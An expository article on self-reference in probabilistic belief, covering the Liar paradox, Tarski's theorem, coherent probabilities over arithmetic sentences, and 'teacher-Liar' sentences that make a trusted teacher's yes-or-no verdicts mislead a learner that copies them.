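# Liar sentences about a trusted teacher: self-reference in probabilistic belief

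## What are the Liar paradox, Tarski's theorem and a probability over sentences?

Self-reference in probabilistic belief is a topic in logic and formal epistemology. A reasoner, called the learner, assigns probabilities to sentences and corrects them using the verdicts of a teacher it considers wise. A problem arises when the learner's language can describe the teacher, as in the sentence "the teacher will reject this sentence". Suppose the teacher must answer yes or no. If it answers no, it has rejected the sentence, so the sentence is true and the verdict is wrong. If it answers yes, it has not rejected the sentence, so the sentence is false and the verdict is again wrong. Even a wise teacher must therefore judge this sentence wrongly, and a learner that adopts every verdict will adopt the wrong one too.

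The sentence is related to the Liar paradox, an ancient puzzle about someone who says that what he is now saying is untrue. In the early 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski used this sort of puzzle to prove theorems about arithmetic. Most of the problems with probabilities arise for the same reasons, so the theorems come first.

### How arithmetic names its own sentences

The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (the number plus one), addition, multiplication and equality, along with variables over the natural numbers and the usual logical words. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms in this language. The axioms are meant to describe the standard model, which consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication. They also hold in nonstandard models, which have extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers.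 Nonstandard models matter once we assign probabilities to sentences.

None of this vocabulary is about sentences, so Gödel gave every string of symbols a code number. For example, if the symbol "0" has number 1 and the symbol "=" has number 3, we can code a string by raising successive primes to the numbers of its symbols and multiplying the results. The sentence 0 = 0 then has the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. The language has a name for 270 (the zero symbol with 270 successor symbols in front of it), so it has a name for the sentence. From here on, 'φ' stands for the name of the code number of φ.

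Under such a coding, questions about grammar and proof become questions about numbers, such as whether a number codes a sentence, which number results from putting a name in place of a variable, and whether a number codes a correct proof of a given sentence. A machine can settle each of these by calculation, and PA can define any relation that a machine can settle in this way.

The diagonal lemma follows. For every formula Q(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that PA proves

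G ↔ Q('G').

So G is provably equivalent to the statement that G's own code number has the property Q. The proof takes four steps.

1. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula A(x) to the code of A('A'), the sentence that results from putting the formula's own name in place of its variable. Computing d is mechanical, so PA can define it.
2. Given Q(x), let B(x) be the formula Q(d(x)).
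3. Let G be the sentence B('B'). Written out, G is Q(d('B')).
4. By the definition of d, d('B') is the code of B('B'), and B('B') is G. PA can verify this calculation, so PA proves G ↔ Q('G').

G refers to itself by containing a recipe whose result is G's code number, so it doesn't need to contain its own name. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, also describes a more direct route. If "Jack" names the string of words "Jack is short", that sentence is about itself, and it is harmless and true. In his view, Gödel's work made self-referential sentences "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself". Banning them would mean giving up a good deal of arithmetic too.

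### The Liar

Tarski's test for a truth predicate is a schema, with one instance for every sentence φ:

True('φ') ↔ φ.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits the schema into two rules, capture (from φ, infer that φ is true) and release (from the truth of φ, infer φ). Now apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not True(x)". The result is a Liar sentence L with

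L ↔ not True('L').

The contradiction takes only a few lines.

1. Either L is true or L is not true.
2. Suppose L is true. By release, L. By the equivalence above, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Suppose L is not true. By the equivalence, L. By capture, L is true, which contradicts the supposition again.
4. Both cases end in contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, 1 = 0 included.

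Any remedy has to restrict the truth schema or change the logic more thoroughly than by deleting one law. Allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false is not enough by itself, because L contains "not true" rather than "false", and a sentence with no truth value is not true. Giving up line 1 is not enough either. Supposing that L is true leads to a contradiction, so L is not true, by ordinary reductio. But "L is not true" is L itself, so by capture L is true.

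The circle can also run through several speakers. In the encyclopedia's example, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, while Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither mentions their own words. In Kripke's example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false, except for one more, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, his claim is true exactly when Nixon's extra assertion is false, and that assertion is false exactly when Jones's claim is false. Jones's sentence is an ordinary political claim, and only the facts about Nixon make it paradoxical. Kripke concludes that no test of wording or meaning will separate paradoxical sentences from the rest, so a learner can't rely on a list of forms to avoid asking the teacher about.

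### Tarski's theorem and its scope

The derivation above assumed a truth predicate. Tarski's undefinability theorem concerns whether arithmetic can define one. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) states the theorem for any model M of PA: there is no formula θ(x) in the language of arithmetic such that, for every sentence φ of that language, θ('φ') holds in M if and only if φ holds in M. When M is the standard model, this means that arithmetical truth is not definable in arithmetic.

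The proof uses the same self-reference as the Liar. Given a candidate θ, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G, which can be written down explicitly, for which PA proves G ↔ not θ('G'). Whatever PA proves holds in M, so θ is wrong about G. Provability is an example of a candidate that fails this way. Arithmetic can define "PA proves x", and applying the diagonal lemma to its negation gives Gödel's sentence. Provability is not the same as truth, because this sentence is true in the standard model although PA does not prove it.

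Tarski's theorem allows a richer language to define truth for a poorer one, as set theory does for arithmetic. Arithmetic can also define truth for parts of itself. Mercier and colleagues note that, for any fixed bound on how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate, PA has a truth predicate for the sentences within the bound. We can also add a new symbol True to PA, along with the schema for all sentences that don't contain True, without causing a contradiction. The contradiction arises only when the schema also covers sentences that contain True.

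Tarski avoids the paradox with a hierarchy of languages. The first, L₀, has no truth predicate. The second, L₁, has a predicate True₁ for the sentences of L₀, the third, L₂, has True₂ for those of L₁, and so on. No language in the hierarchy has a truth predicate for its own sentences, so none can express the Liar. Kripke's main objection is that speakers don't know which level they are on. Suppose Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, but the hierarchy doesn't allow this, because a remark can only cover remarks on lower levels. Yet it is often easy to see who is right. If Dean has made one true statement about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's remark is true. A learner and a teacher who make claims about each other's judgments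 are in much the same position as Dean and Nixon.

Kripke's proposal has a single truth predicate, which is undefined for some sentences. The predicate has an extension (the sentences it is true of) and an antiextension (those it is false of), and both start empty. One then evaluates every sentence as far as possible by the logician Stephen Kleene's rules, under which "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined. "Snow is white" is true at this stage. Next, one adds the true sentences to the extension and the false ones to the antiextension, and evaluates every sentence again. Now "'snow is white' is true" is true as well. Once a sentence has a truth value, it keeps it. Since there are only so many sentences, the process must eventually stop adding anything new, possibly after infinitely many steps. Kripke calls such a stage a fixed point.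 At a fixed point, the predicate's extension is exactly the set of true sentences in a language that contains the predicate itself.

The Liar has no truth value at this fixed point or at any other fixed point reached from a different start, which is how Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence. "This sentence is true" is merely ungrounded, since the process never gives it a value but one could consistently stipulate that it is true, or that it is false. One can say from outside the language that the Liar is not true, but within the language "the Liar is not true" is equivalent to the Liar itself and has no value. "L or not L" also lacks a value under Kleene's rules. Kripke allows other rules, among them Bas van Fraassen's supervaluations, on which a sentence is true if it comes out true however one completes the truth predicate. These make "L or not L" true, though neither half of it is true.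 This choice is awkward for probabilities because the ordinary axioms give every sentence of the form "φ or not φ" probability 1.

### Probabilities over sentences

A learner that is unsure which sentences are true has a function P that gives each sentence of its language a probability from 0 to 1. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) add empirical symbols to the language of arithmetic, such as a predicate that holds of n when the nth toss of a coin lands heads. A predicate for "the teacher rejects the sentence with code number n" can be added in the same way, and the diagonal lemma then gives a well-defined formula for "the teacher will reject this sentence".

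Fix a background theory T, such as PA. The function P is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- if T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if T proves not φ, then P(φ) = 0;
- if T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Logically equivalent sentences then have the same probability. Suppose T proves φ ↔ ψ. Then T proves that exactly one of φ and "not ψ" holds, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) = 1. For the same reason, P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1, and so P(φ) = P(ψ). Many of the later problems depend on this fact, because the diagonal lemma produces unexpected equivalences.

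For example, let A be "the teacher accepts the first sentence put to it", B "the teacher accepts the second", and C "the teacher accepts at least one of the two". Suppose P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.5 and P(C) = 0.8. These values fix the weights of the four possible outcomes: 0.3 for accepting both, 0.3 for the first only, 0.2 for the second only and 0.2 for neither. The weights are all at least zero and add up to 1, so the assignment is coherent. If P(C) were 0.55 instead, with P(A) and P(B) unchanged, "the second only" would need weight P(C) − P(A) = −0.05. No coherent P has these values, because C follows from A and so can't be less probable than A.

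The same picture works for the whole language, with the four cases replaced by the complete consistent theories that extend T. A theory is complete if it contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Each of these theories therefore fully describes one way things could be, consistent with T. Gaifman showed in 1964 that any P that meets the three conditions comes from a distribution of weight over these theories, with P(φ) equal to the total weight of the theories that contain φ. *Logical Induction* (2016) uses this result for its own probabilities.

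Coherence requires a learner to give probability 1 to every theorem of T, however long its shortest proof, so a coherent learner has no doubts about the trillionth digit of π. It can be unsure only about sentences that T neither proves nor refutes, which include empirical claims and some purely mathematical ones. Coherence allows a wide range of probabilities for these mathematical sentences. One example is the statement that PA is consistent, meaning that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this statement if PA is consistent, and PA does not refute it either, because it is true. A coherent P over PA may therefore give it probability 0.9, 0.5 or even 0.

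Something seems wrong with the lower values. For each particular number n, PA does prove that n is not the code of such a proof. A learner with P = 0 for consistency is certain that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, while being equally certain of each number 0, 1, 2, … that it is not the one. The Gaifman condition rules this out. For every formula F(x),

P(there is an n with F(n)) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(N)) as N → ∞.

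So the probability that some n has F is the limit of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions, and the probability that every n has F is the limit of the probabilities of the finite conjunctions. With a fair coin, the probability of at least one head in the first N tosses is 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. This tends to 1 as N grows, so the condition gives "some toss lands heads" probability 1. In the consistency example, every finite conjunction has probability 1, so consistency must also have probability 1.

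The condition gives zero total probability to theories that contain "some n has F" together with "not F(0)", "not F(1)" and so on for every ordinary number. Such theories are consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of these sentences, but they have only nonstandard models, where the n that has F is one of the extra elements. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) makes the corresponding point for a stronger logic, where the condition in effect confines probability to interpretations in which the language has names for enough objects to tell different functions apart.

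The Gaifman condition is hard to reject intuitively, but it has drastic consequences. Mercier and colleagues prove that if P is coherent over PA and satisfies the condition, then P assigns 1 to every sentence of arithmetic that is true in the standard model and 0 to every one that is false. The proof uses induction on quantifiers. PA already decides the sentences without quantifiers, so P gives them their correct values. When a sentence adds a "there is", its probability is the limit of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its instances. Those probabilities are already correct, so the limit is 1 if some instance is true and 0 if none is. The learner therefore knows all of arithmetic, though it may still be unsure about other things, such as coins and teachers.

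Tarski's theorem now implies that no formula of arithmetic can define P, because "P gives x probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth. Gaifman and Snir drew this conclusion in 1982 for their own probabilities, which give 1 to every arithmetical truth from the outset. They called a probability definable when arithmetic can define its values on the simplest empirical sentences, those built from statements about things like particular tosses, because these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues find this definition unsatisfying, and their objection seems reasonable, since the language included arithmetic so that sentences using it could be assigned probabilities.

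If P need not satisfy the Gaifman condition, arithmetic can define a coherent P. Mercier and colleagues start from the theorems of PA and go through all sentences in a fixed order, adding each one unless the sentences already included refute it, in which case they add its negation. This produces a complete consistent theory. Different starting assumptions about the empirical facts lead to different theories, and a weighted average of finitely many of them is a coherent P that can be updated on evidence. No machine can compute this P exactly, though one can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that eventually settles on the right value, without any sign of when it has settled. Because a formula of arithmetic defines P, the diagonal lemma implies that for any threshold, there is a sentence equivalent to the statement that P gives that sentence a probability below the threshold.

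## What goes wrong when a reasoner's probabilities can be described in its own language?

Suppose we add a symbol for P to the language of arithmetic, so that sentences can compare the learner's probabilities with fractions such as 1/2, and the learner gives these new sentences probabilities too. From here on, P(φ) is the number the learner actually gives φ, while P('φ'), with quotation marks, is the expression for that number in the learner's own language. The diagonal lemma applies to the larger language as well and supplies a sentence G with

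G ↔ P('G') < 1/2.

So G is equivalent to the statement that the learner gives G a probability below one half. *Logical Induction* calls such sentences probabilistic versions of the Liar.

Adding the new symbol to the language doesn't by itself make the learner incoherent. The background theory T has no axioms about the symbol, so T neither proves nor refutes G, and a coherent P may give G any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose P(G) = 0.7. Since G and "P('G') < 1/2" are provably equivalent, the learner also gives 0.7 to the statement that its probability for G is below one half, so it is fairly confident of something false about itself. P is still coherent, because coherence only constrains how the learner's probabilities relate to one another. Adding axioms to T that require the symbol to obey the laws of probability doesn't change this, because the learner can know that its probabilities are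 coherent and still be wrong about what they are.

### Demski's exchange of 2009

In *self-referential probability theory*, a post to an online discussion group, Demski (2009) describes his own flawed argument that a "naive probability theory", meaning one that allows self-referential sentences, must be inconsistent. He had been thinking of probability as a generalisation of truth values, with numbers between 0 and 1 in place of true and false, so he expected it to fail for the same reason as a naive theory of truth. He posted the argument to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence, where Matthias Heger found the flaw.

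The argument needed to assume that if φ, then P(φ) = 1, and if not φ, then P(φ) = 0, which is a counterpart of Tarski's schema for probability. G does then produce a contradiction. If G holds, then P(G) = 1, which is not below 1/2, so G fails. If G fails, then P(G) = 0, which is below 1/2, so G holds. But nobody should accept this assumption, because it would make a learner certain of rain whenever rain was coming, and we use probabilities because learners don't know such things. Demski agreed, and concluded that self-referential probability appears to be consistent, or is at least immune to the most obvious translation of the Liar.

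He then sketched a use for it. A system with probabilities about its own probabilities might learn about itself over time, and so climb Tarski's hierarchy of languages instead of staying on one level. He listed what was still missing, including a rule for learning mathematics. A coherent learner already gives every consequence of its axioms probability 1, so it has nothing left to update on. He suggested starting the axioms at a probability below 1, but had no satisfactory rule for what should happen next.

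Demski's revised conclusion is right about the bare symbol. But his plan needs more than that, because a system that learns about itself should end up with accurate beliefs about itself, and requiring this accuracy reintroduces the Liar paradox.

### Exact self-knowledge

The natural requirement is that the learner knows its own probabilities:

if P(φ) = x, then P(P('φ') = x) = 1.

This requirement is much weaker than the schema that Heger rejected. The learner can be entirely ignorant about rain, as long as it can tell how confident it is of rain. Yet no coherent P meets it, because every possible value of P(G) leads to a contradiction.

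- Suppose P(G) = x, with x below 1/2. By self-knowledge, the learner is certain that P('G') = x. It follows by arithmetic that P('G') < 1/2, so the learner is certain of that too. This statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is not below 1/2.
- Suppose P(G) = x, with x equal to 1/2 or more. The learner is again certain that P('G') = x, and so certain that P('G') is not below 1/2. This is equivalent to "not G", so P(not G) = 1 and P(G) = 0, which is below 1/2.

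The argument assumes more self-knowledge than it needs, because the learner only has to know which side of 1/2 the number x falls on. The same two cases also work with any other threshold above 0, up to and including 1.

A learner with no access to its own probabilities can coherently assign a probability to G, as the example with 0.7 showed. But dropping the requirement of self-knowledge doesn't help with every learner, because some have it anyway. Suppose a machine could calculate P(φ) exactly for every sentence φ. Then P would be definable in PA, and for each φ, PA could prove the correct statement of the form P('φ') = x by going through the calculation. A coherent learner would then be certain of each of its own values, which the two cases above rule out. So no machine can calculate a coherent P over PA exactly for every sentence. This includes the coherent P that Mercier and colleagues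 define, which no machine can compute exactly.

### Why degrees are not enough

Suppose truth itself came in degrees, and "not φ" had degree 1 − v whenever φ had degree v. The Liar is equivalent to its own negation, so its degree would have to satisfy v = 1 − v, and it could consistently have degree 1/2.

Probabilities behave differently because they measure confidence in sentences that are still simply true or false. G is an ordinary statement about a number. Once P(G) is fixed, the number is either below 1/2 or not, and no third case is available however finely we divide the scale. Self-knowledge passes this sharp division back to the learner. If the learner gives G the probability p and knows that it does, then coherence requires it to give G the probability f(p), where

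f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

The learner needs a p with f(p) = p. There is none, because f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2 without ever equalling p. The rule v ↦ 1 − v has no jump, and it equals v at v = 1/2. So intermediate values help only when the condition varies continuously with the value, and a language that can express "below 1/2" can express a condition that jumps.

Without self-knowledge, there is no contradiction, but the learner's probability for G is still inaccurate. If P(G) is 1/2 or more, G is false, so P(G) is at least 1/2 away from the truth value 0. If P(G) is below 1/2, G is true, so P(G) is more than 1/2 away from the truth value 1. The best available choice is exactly 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin, even though G is only about the learner's own state.

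The same thing can happen without any coding of sentences. In a later blog post, *Truth and AI* (2012), Demski describes a demon who calculates the learner's probabilities for the next observation and then shows it the outcome it considers least probable. With two outcomes, the first occurs exactly when its probability is below one half, except in a tie, which the demon may break either way. This hypothesis is easy to describe, but a learner that predicts by weighing possible models of the world can't include it among them, because coming to believe it would change the predictions the demon was acting on. Instead, Demski says, the learner's beliefs drift towards treating the outcomes as random, as in the calculation for G, and this keeps its errors as small as the situation allows.

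Degrees of belief have one advantage over Kripke's approach, in which paradoxical sentences have no truth value, because probabilities give every sentence some value. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, excerpts a draft by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The draft criticises Kripke's languages for having no predicate for "undefined" and no limit on how many sentences end up undefined, including many that are not pathological. It claims that a language can contain its own probability function even though it can't contain its own truth predicate. The two cases above don't refute this claim, because the draft requires only that the learner be certain of open intervals around its own probability, not of its exact value.

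### Certainty about certainty

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) show in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* that a learner that can't know all its probabilities can't even know which sentences it is certain of, though in a slightly different sense. "Type-free" means that the probabilities apply to sentences that themselves mention probability. Their basic system is a set of axioms about the symbol P, so the argument takes place inside the learner's language. The system contains arithmetic, classical logic, the usual probability laws for finitely many sentences, and a rule called Necessitation, which lets one infer that φ has probability 1 once the system has proved φ. They justify this rule on the grounds that whatever follows from mathematics and the laws of rational probability is necessary, and so deserves certainty.

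Write C(φ) for the sentence "φ has probability 1". The principle they add is

if C(φ), then C(C(φ)).

In words, if φ is certain, then it is certain that φ is certain. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not certain", and a contradiction then follows in eight lines.

1. λ ↔ not C(λ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. C(if C(λ), then not λ). The conditional inside the brackets follows from line 1, so the system proves it, and Necessitation makes it certain.
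3. If C(C(λ)), then C(not λ). When a conditional is certain, its second half is at least as probable as its first.
4. If C(λ), then C(C(λ)). This is the added principle, applied to λ.
5. If C(λ), then C(not λ), from lines 4 and 3.
6. Not C(λ). If λ had probability 1, then by line 5 "not λ" would have probability 1 as well, but the two probabilities add up to 1.
7. λ, from lines 6 and 1.
8. C(λ), by Necessitation, since the system has now proved λ. This contradicts line 6.

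The proof does not assume that whatever is certain is true. The ordinary Liar needs the corresponding assumption for truth, called release. Cieśliński and colleagues reject the assumption for probability 1 because a rational person can be certain of something false. They also note that it would contradict Necessitation without any further principle, a result known as the Kaplan–Montague paradox. The added principle looks harmless by comparison, since it concerns only the learner's beliefs about its own beliefs.

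They note that the proof rules out making the added principle a law of rational belief, which the learner would then have to be certain of. It doesn't rule out a learner for which every instance of the principle happens to be true, because line 8 applies Necessitation to a sentence whose proof used the principle, and that step is legitimate only if the principle is itself an axiom.

Lines 1 to 7 use the principle only for λ, so the basic system without the principle proves that the instance for λ implies λ. Conversely, if λ holds, then λ is not certain, so the instance, which begins "if λ is certain", is true because its condition is false. λ is therefore equivalent to the instance in line 4, and a coherent learner of this kind gives both the same probability. By line 6, this probability is below 1. The learner would have the self-knowledge that the principle describes, but it could never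 be fully certain that it had it.

The exact self-knowledge in the previous argument leads to a contradiction even if the learner has no opinion about whether it has self-knowledge. This is because exact self-knowledge, unlike the principle about certainty, also applies to sentences the learner is unsure of. If the learner is unsure of λ, it must be certain that it is unsure, and this makes it certain of λ.

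Cieśliński and colleagues test three related principles in the same way, adding each to the basic system as an axiom.

| Principle | Result |
|---|---|
| If φ is certain, it is certain that φ is certain | Inconsistent |
| If φ is not certain, it is certain that φ is not certain | Inconsistent |
| If it is certain that φ is not certain, then φ is not certain | Inconsistent |
| If it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain | Consistent |

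The third is perhaps the most surprising, because it doesn't require the learner to notice anything about itself. It only forbids the learner from being certain that it is unsure of φ when it is in fact certain of φ. Suppose λ were certain. Since λ is equivalent to "λ is not certain", it would also be certain that λ is not certain, and the principle would then imply that λ is not certain. This contradicts the supposition, so λ is not certain. That conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the system has proved λ. Necessitation then makes λ certain, which is a contradiction.

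The fourth principle forbids the opposite mistake, being certain that one is certain of φ when one isn't. This principle can be kept, but it is of limited use to a learner that needs to know its own probabilities, because it never requires the learner to be certain of anything about them.

Jonathan Weisberg calls the first principle Luminosity. Cieśliński and colleagues connect their results with Timothy Williamson's case against luminosity in general. A mental state is luminous if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that they are. Williamson's argument depends on how finely people can discriminate between neighbouring states, so a sharper mind might conceivably escape it. A sharper mind would not escape the argument from λ, because the learner in that argument already has perfect logic.

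## How does a sentence about the teacher mislead a learner who trusts the verdict?

A sentence about the learner's own probabilities causes trouble only for the learner, because anyone else can look at those probabilities and work out whether the sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* makes this point with an example from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, "You do not believe this sentence." If you believe it, it is false, and if you don't, it is true. Philosophers call someone in this position an anti-expert, because their opinion on the matter is reliably wrong. You can't work out whether the sentence is true from what you believe, as an outsider can.

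A learner may therefore have reason to pass such sentences on to a teacher. But a language that can describe the teacher also contains sentences about which the teacher is the anti-expert. For those sentences, the learner has the advantage of being the outsider, which it gives up if it simply adopts the teacher's verdict.

### A teacher that answers yes or no

Suppose the teacher answers yes or no to every sentence, where yes accepts the sentence and no rejects it. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence, which will now have the name λ, with

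λ ↔ the teacher answers no to 'λ'.

If the teacher answers no to λ, λ is true, and if the teacher answers yes, it is false. A sentence like this, which makes either answer wrong, is a teacher-Liar. "The teacher does not answer yes to this sentence" is also a teacher-Liar, and it differs from λ only if the teacher may stay silent.

λ is less paradoxical than the Liar. It is about an answer and doesn't mention truth, so once the teacher has answered, λ is true or false like any other sentence about what someone did. Classical logic has no difficulty with it, and the only thing that goes wrong is the verdict. The error doesn't reflect badly on the teacher either. The teacher may know all of arithmetic, foresee its own answer and know that the answer will be wrong, and it still has no better one to give.

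Thinking harder about λ doesn't help the teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar predicament, due to Brian Skyrms, in which a psychologist offers you a red box and a blue box. He can predict your choice with 90% accuracy, and he has put one dollar in the box he expects you to choose and ten dollars in the other. As soon as you settle on either box, you have a reason to prefer the other. Similarly, a teacher inclined to answer no to λ has a reason to answer yes, and then a reason to answer no again. It could stop by tossing a coin, but either answer would be wrong, whereas you would still get the ten dollars one time in ten.

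Hiding the verdict doesn't help either. The same encyclopedia entry discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which Predictor has all the data, laws and calculating power needed to foresee other people's choices, while Avoider wants above all to escape prediction. Predictor keeps its prediction secret, but Avoider has the same data and power, so it can work out the prediction and do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that the two may not both be able to finish their calculations, because the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. This objection doesn't apply to λ, because nobody has to work out the teacher's answer to make it wrong. The answer determines whether λ is true even if nobody hears it.

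The teacher can do a little better if it answers equivalent sentences differently. Suppose it has answered no to λ, and someone then asks it about the sentence "The teacher answers no to λ." The correct reply is yes, and the teacher can give it because this second sentence is about the answer to λ, not the answer to the second sentence itself. But the two sentences are provably equivalent, so a teacher that always gives equivalent sentences the same answer will be wrong about both.

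The error can also come from a pair of sentences, neither of which mentions itself. Let A be "the teacher answers yes to B", and let B be "the teacher answers no to A". The verdict on A is right exactly when the two answers are the same, and the verdict on B is right exactly when they differ. So exactly one verdict is always wrong, and the teacher's answers determine which.

Suppose the learner copies the teacher, assigning probability 0.99 to a sentence after a yes and 0.01 after a no. A bet on λ pays 1 if λ is true and nothing otherwise, and the learner treats its probability for λ as a fair price for it.

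- After a yes, the learner buys the bet for 0.99. λ is false, so the bet pays nothing and the learner loses 0.99.
- After a no, the learner sells the bet for 0.01. λ is true, so the learner has to pay out 1 and again loses 0.99.

The learner loses the bet because its probabilities are incoherent. The person on the other side has heard the same verdict and needs no information that the learner lacks. After the teacher answers yes to λ, the learner gives probability 0 to "the teacher answers no to λ" but 0.99 to λ, even though the two are equivalent. To keep the 0.99 and be coherent, it would also have to give 0.99 to the teacher's having answered no, and so conclude that it had almost certainly misheard.

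### Copying and conditioning

Bayesians, who treat learning as a matter of updating probabilities, don't recommend copying. Their rule is conditioning. When a learner finds out that E is true, its new probability for φ should be its old conditional probability,

P(φ | E) = P(φ and E) / P(E),

as long as P(E) is above 0. In simple cases the two methods agree. Suppose the learner starts with P(φ) = 1/2 and thinks that the teacher has a 99% chance of judging φ correctly, whether φ is true or false. Then

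P(φ | yes) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

But if the learner had started with P(φ) = 0.01, a yes from the same teacher would have raised P(φ) only to 1/2. Copying gives 0.99 in both cases because it ignores what the learner already knows about φ.

What the learner already knows about λ is enough to settle the matter. It is certain that λ is true if the teacher answers no and false if the teacher answers yes, so

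P(λ | yes) = 0 and P(λ | no) = 1.

A learner that conditions on which answer the teacher gives therefore becomes certain of the truth about λ, even though either answer would be wrong. Before the teacher answers, the learner's probability for λ is its probability that the teacher will answer no.

So the learner can keep conditioning. It has to give up the premise that the teacher is reliable about every sentence. Written out, this premise requires that, for every φ,

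P(φ | the teacher answers yes to 'φ') = 0.99,
P(φ | the teacher answers no to 'φ') = 0.01.

The learner must give at least one of the teacher's two possible answers to λ a probability above 0. Given that answer, λ has probability 0 where the premise requires 0.99, or probability 1 where it requires 0.01. Lowering the 0.99 would not save the premise, because the probability that the teacher is right about λ is exactly 0. A coherent learner therefore can't give the teacher even a 1% chance of being right about each sentence.

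The learner may still believe that 99 out of every 100 of the teacher's answers are correct, which is the kind of claim a good track record supports. To apply that rate to a particular sentence, the learner has to assume that the sentence is like the ones in the record, and it knows that λ is not.

Copying can also give the learner false beliefs about things that have nothing to do with the teacher. Let κ be a sentence with

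κ ↔ if the teacher answers yes to 'κ', then the bridge is safe.

If the teacher answers no, κ's condition is false. In classical logic, a conditional with a false condition is true, so κ is true and the answer is wrong. If the teacher answers yes, κ is true exactly when the bridge is safe. Yes is therefore the only answer that can be right, and a teacher might give it for that reason alone. A learner that copies the teacher then gives κ probability 0.99. Because it heard the teacher say yes, it also knows that the condition holds, so coherence requires it to give at least 0.99 to the claim that the bridge is safe. Unlike with λ, these probabilities are coherent, so the learner has no sign that anything is wrong. The same argument works for "the bridge is not safe" or any other claim.

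A learner that conditions on the teacher's answer would first consider whether the teacher was more likely to answer yes if the bridge was safe than if it wasn't. If the teacher would have answered yes either way, the answer is no evidence about the bridge.

κ has the form of Curry's paradox, which starts from a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then the bridge is safe" and derives that the bridge is safe. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, gives a version in which the ideally rational probability takes the place of the teacher. From a weak principle of deference to this probability, Schechter derives that any claim whatever has rational probability 1.

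### When the learner does not recognise the sentence

Conditioning gives the right answer about λ because the learner knows that λ is a teacher-Liar. The equivalence is provable, and a coherent learner is certain of everything provable. (A reasoner with limited time might well miss it, since the diagonal lemma produces a long formula about numbers with nothing like "this sentence" in it.) But as Kripke's example of Jones and Nixon showed, self-reference can depend on facts outside the sentence, and perfect logic is no help with those. Let ψ be the sentence

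The teacher answers no to the last question of the day.

ψ is an ordinary prediction about a later question if more questions follow, but it is a teacher-Liar if it is the last question. Even the teacher may not know which it is, because the next person may not yet have decided whether to ask anything.

Kripke tells a story about how easily experts can overlook such a paradox. Bertrand Russell, who had done more than almost anyone to draw attention to paradoxes, supposedly once asked his fellow philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell regarded this as the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. Russell apparently didn't notice that if everything else Moore said was true, the reply was paradoxical and not simply false. If the reply was true, Moore had told no falsehoods, so it was false. If it was false, he had told one, so it was true.

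A verdict can also become wrong because people hear it, since some announcements prevent what they predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts D. J. O'Connor's 1948 argument that a teacher who announces a surprise test defeats her own announcement, though she could have given the surprise test if she had kept quiet. The entry replies that students who know a test is coming may still not know the day, which seems right. But when an announcement does prevent what it predicts, a learner that asks a teacher about the matter may be dealing with a teacher-Liar, even though the question doesn't mention the teacher.

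To see what an unrecognised teacher-Liar does to a careful learner, suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that ψ is the last question. If it isn't, the learner gives ψ probability 1/2 and expects the teacher to be right with probability 0.99. Suppose also that the teacher is equally likely to answer yes in both cases, so that a yes is no evidence about whether ψ is a teacher-Liar. Then

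P(ψ | yes) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.891.

The last term is 0 because a teacher-Liar is false if the teacher answers yes. Over 1,000 occasions like this on which the teacher answers yes, the learner should expect these results:

| | Occasions | ψ true | ψ false |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions follow | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| ψ is the last question | 100 | 0 | 100 |

ψ is true on 891 of the 1,000 occasions, just as the learner's probability suggests, and nobody with the same information could do better. Yet on 100 occasions the learner is 89% confident of something false because it trusted a yes. The case of a no is symmetrical. The learner's probability falls to 0.109, and if ψ was the last question, it is true.

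If the learner could recognise the teacher-Liars, it would give them probability 0 after a yes and give the other sentences 0.99. Its inaccuracy, measured as the average squared difference between the probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), would then fall from about 0.097 to about 0.009. Nearly all of the learner's error therefore comes from the teacher-Liars, which make up a tenth of the sentences.

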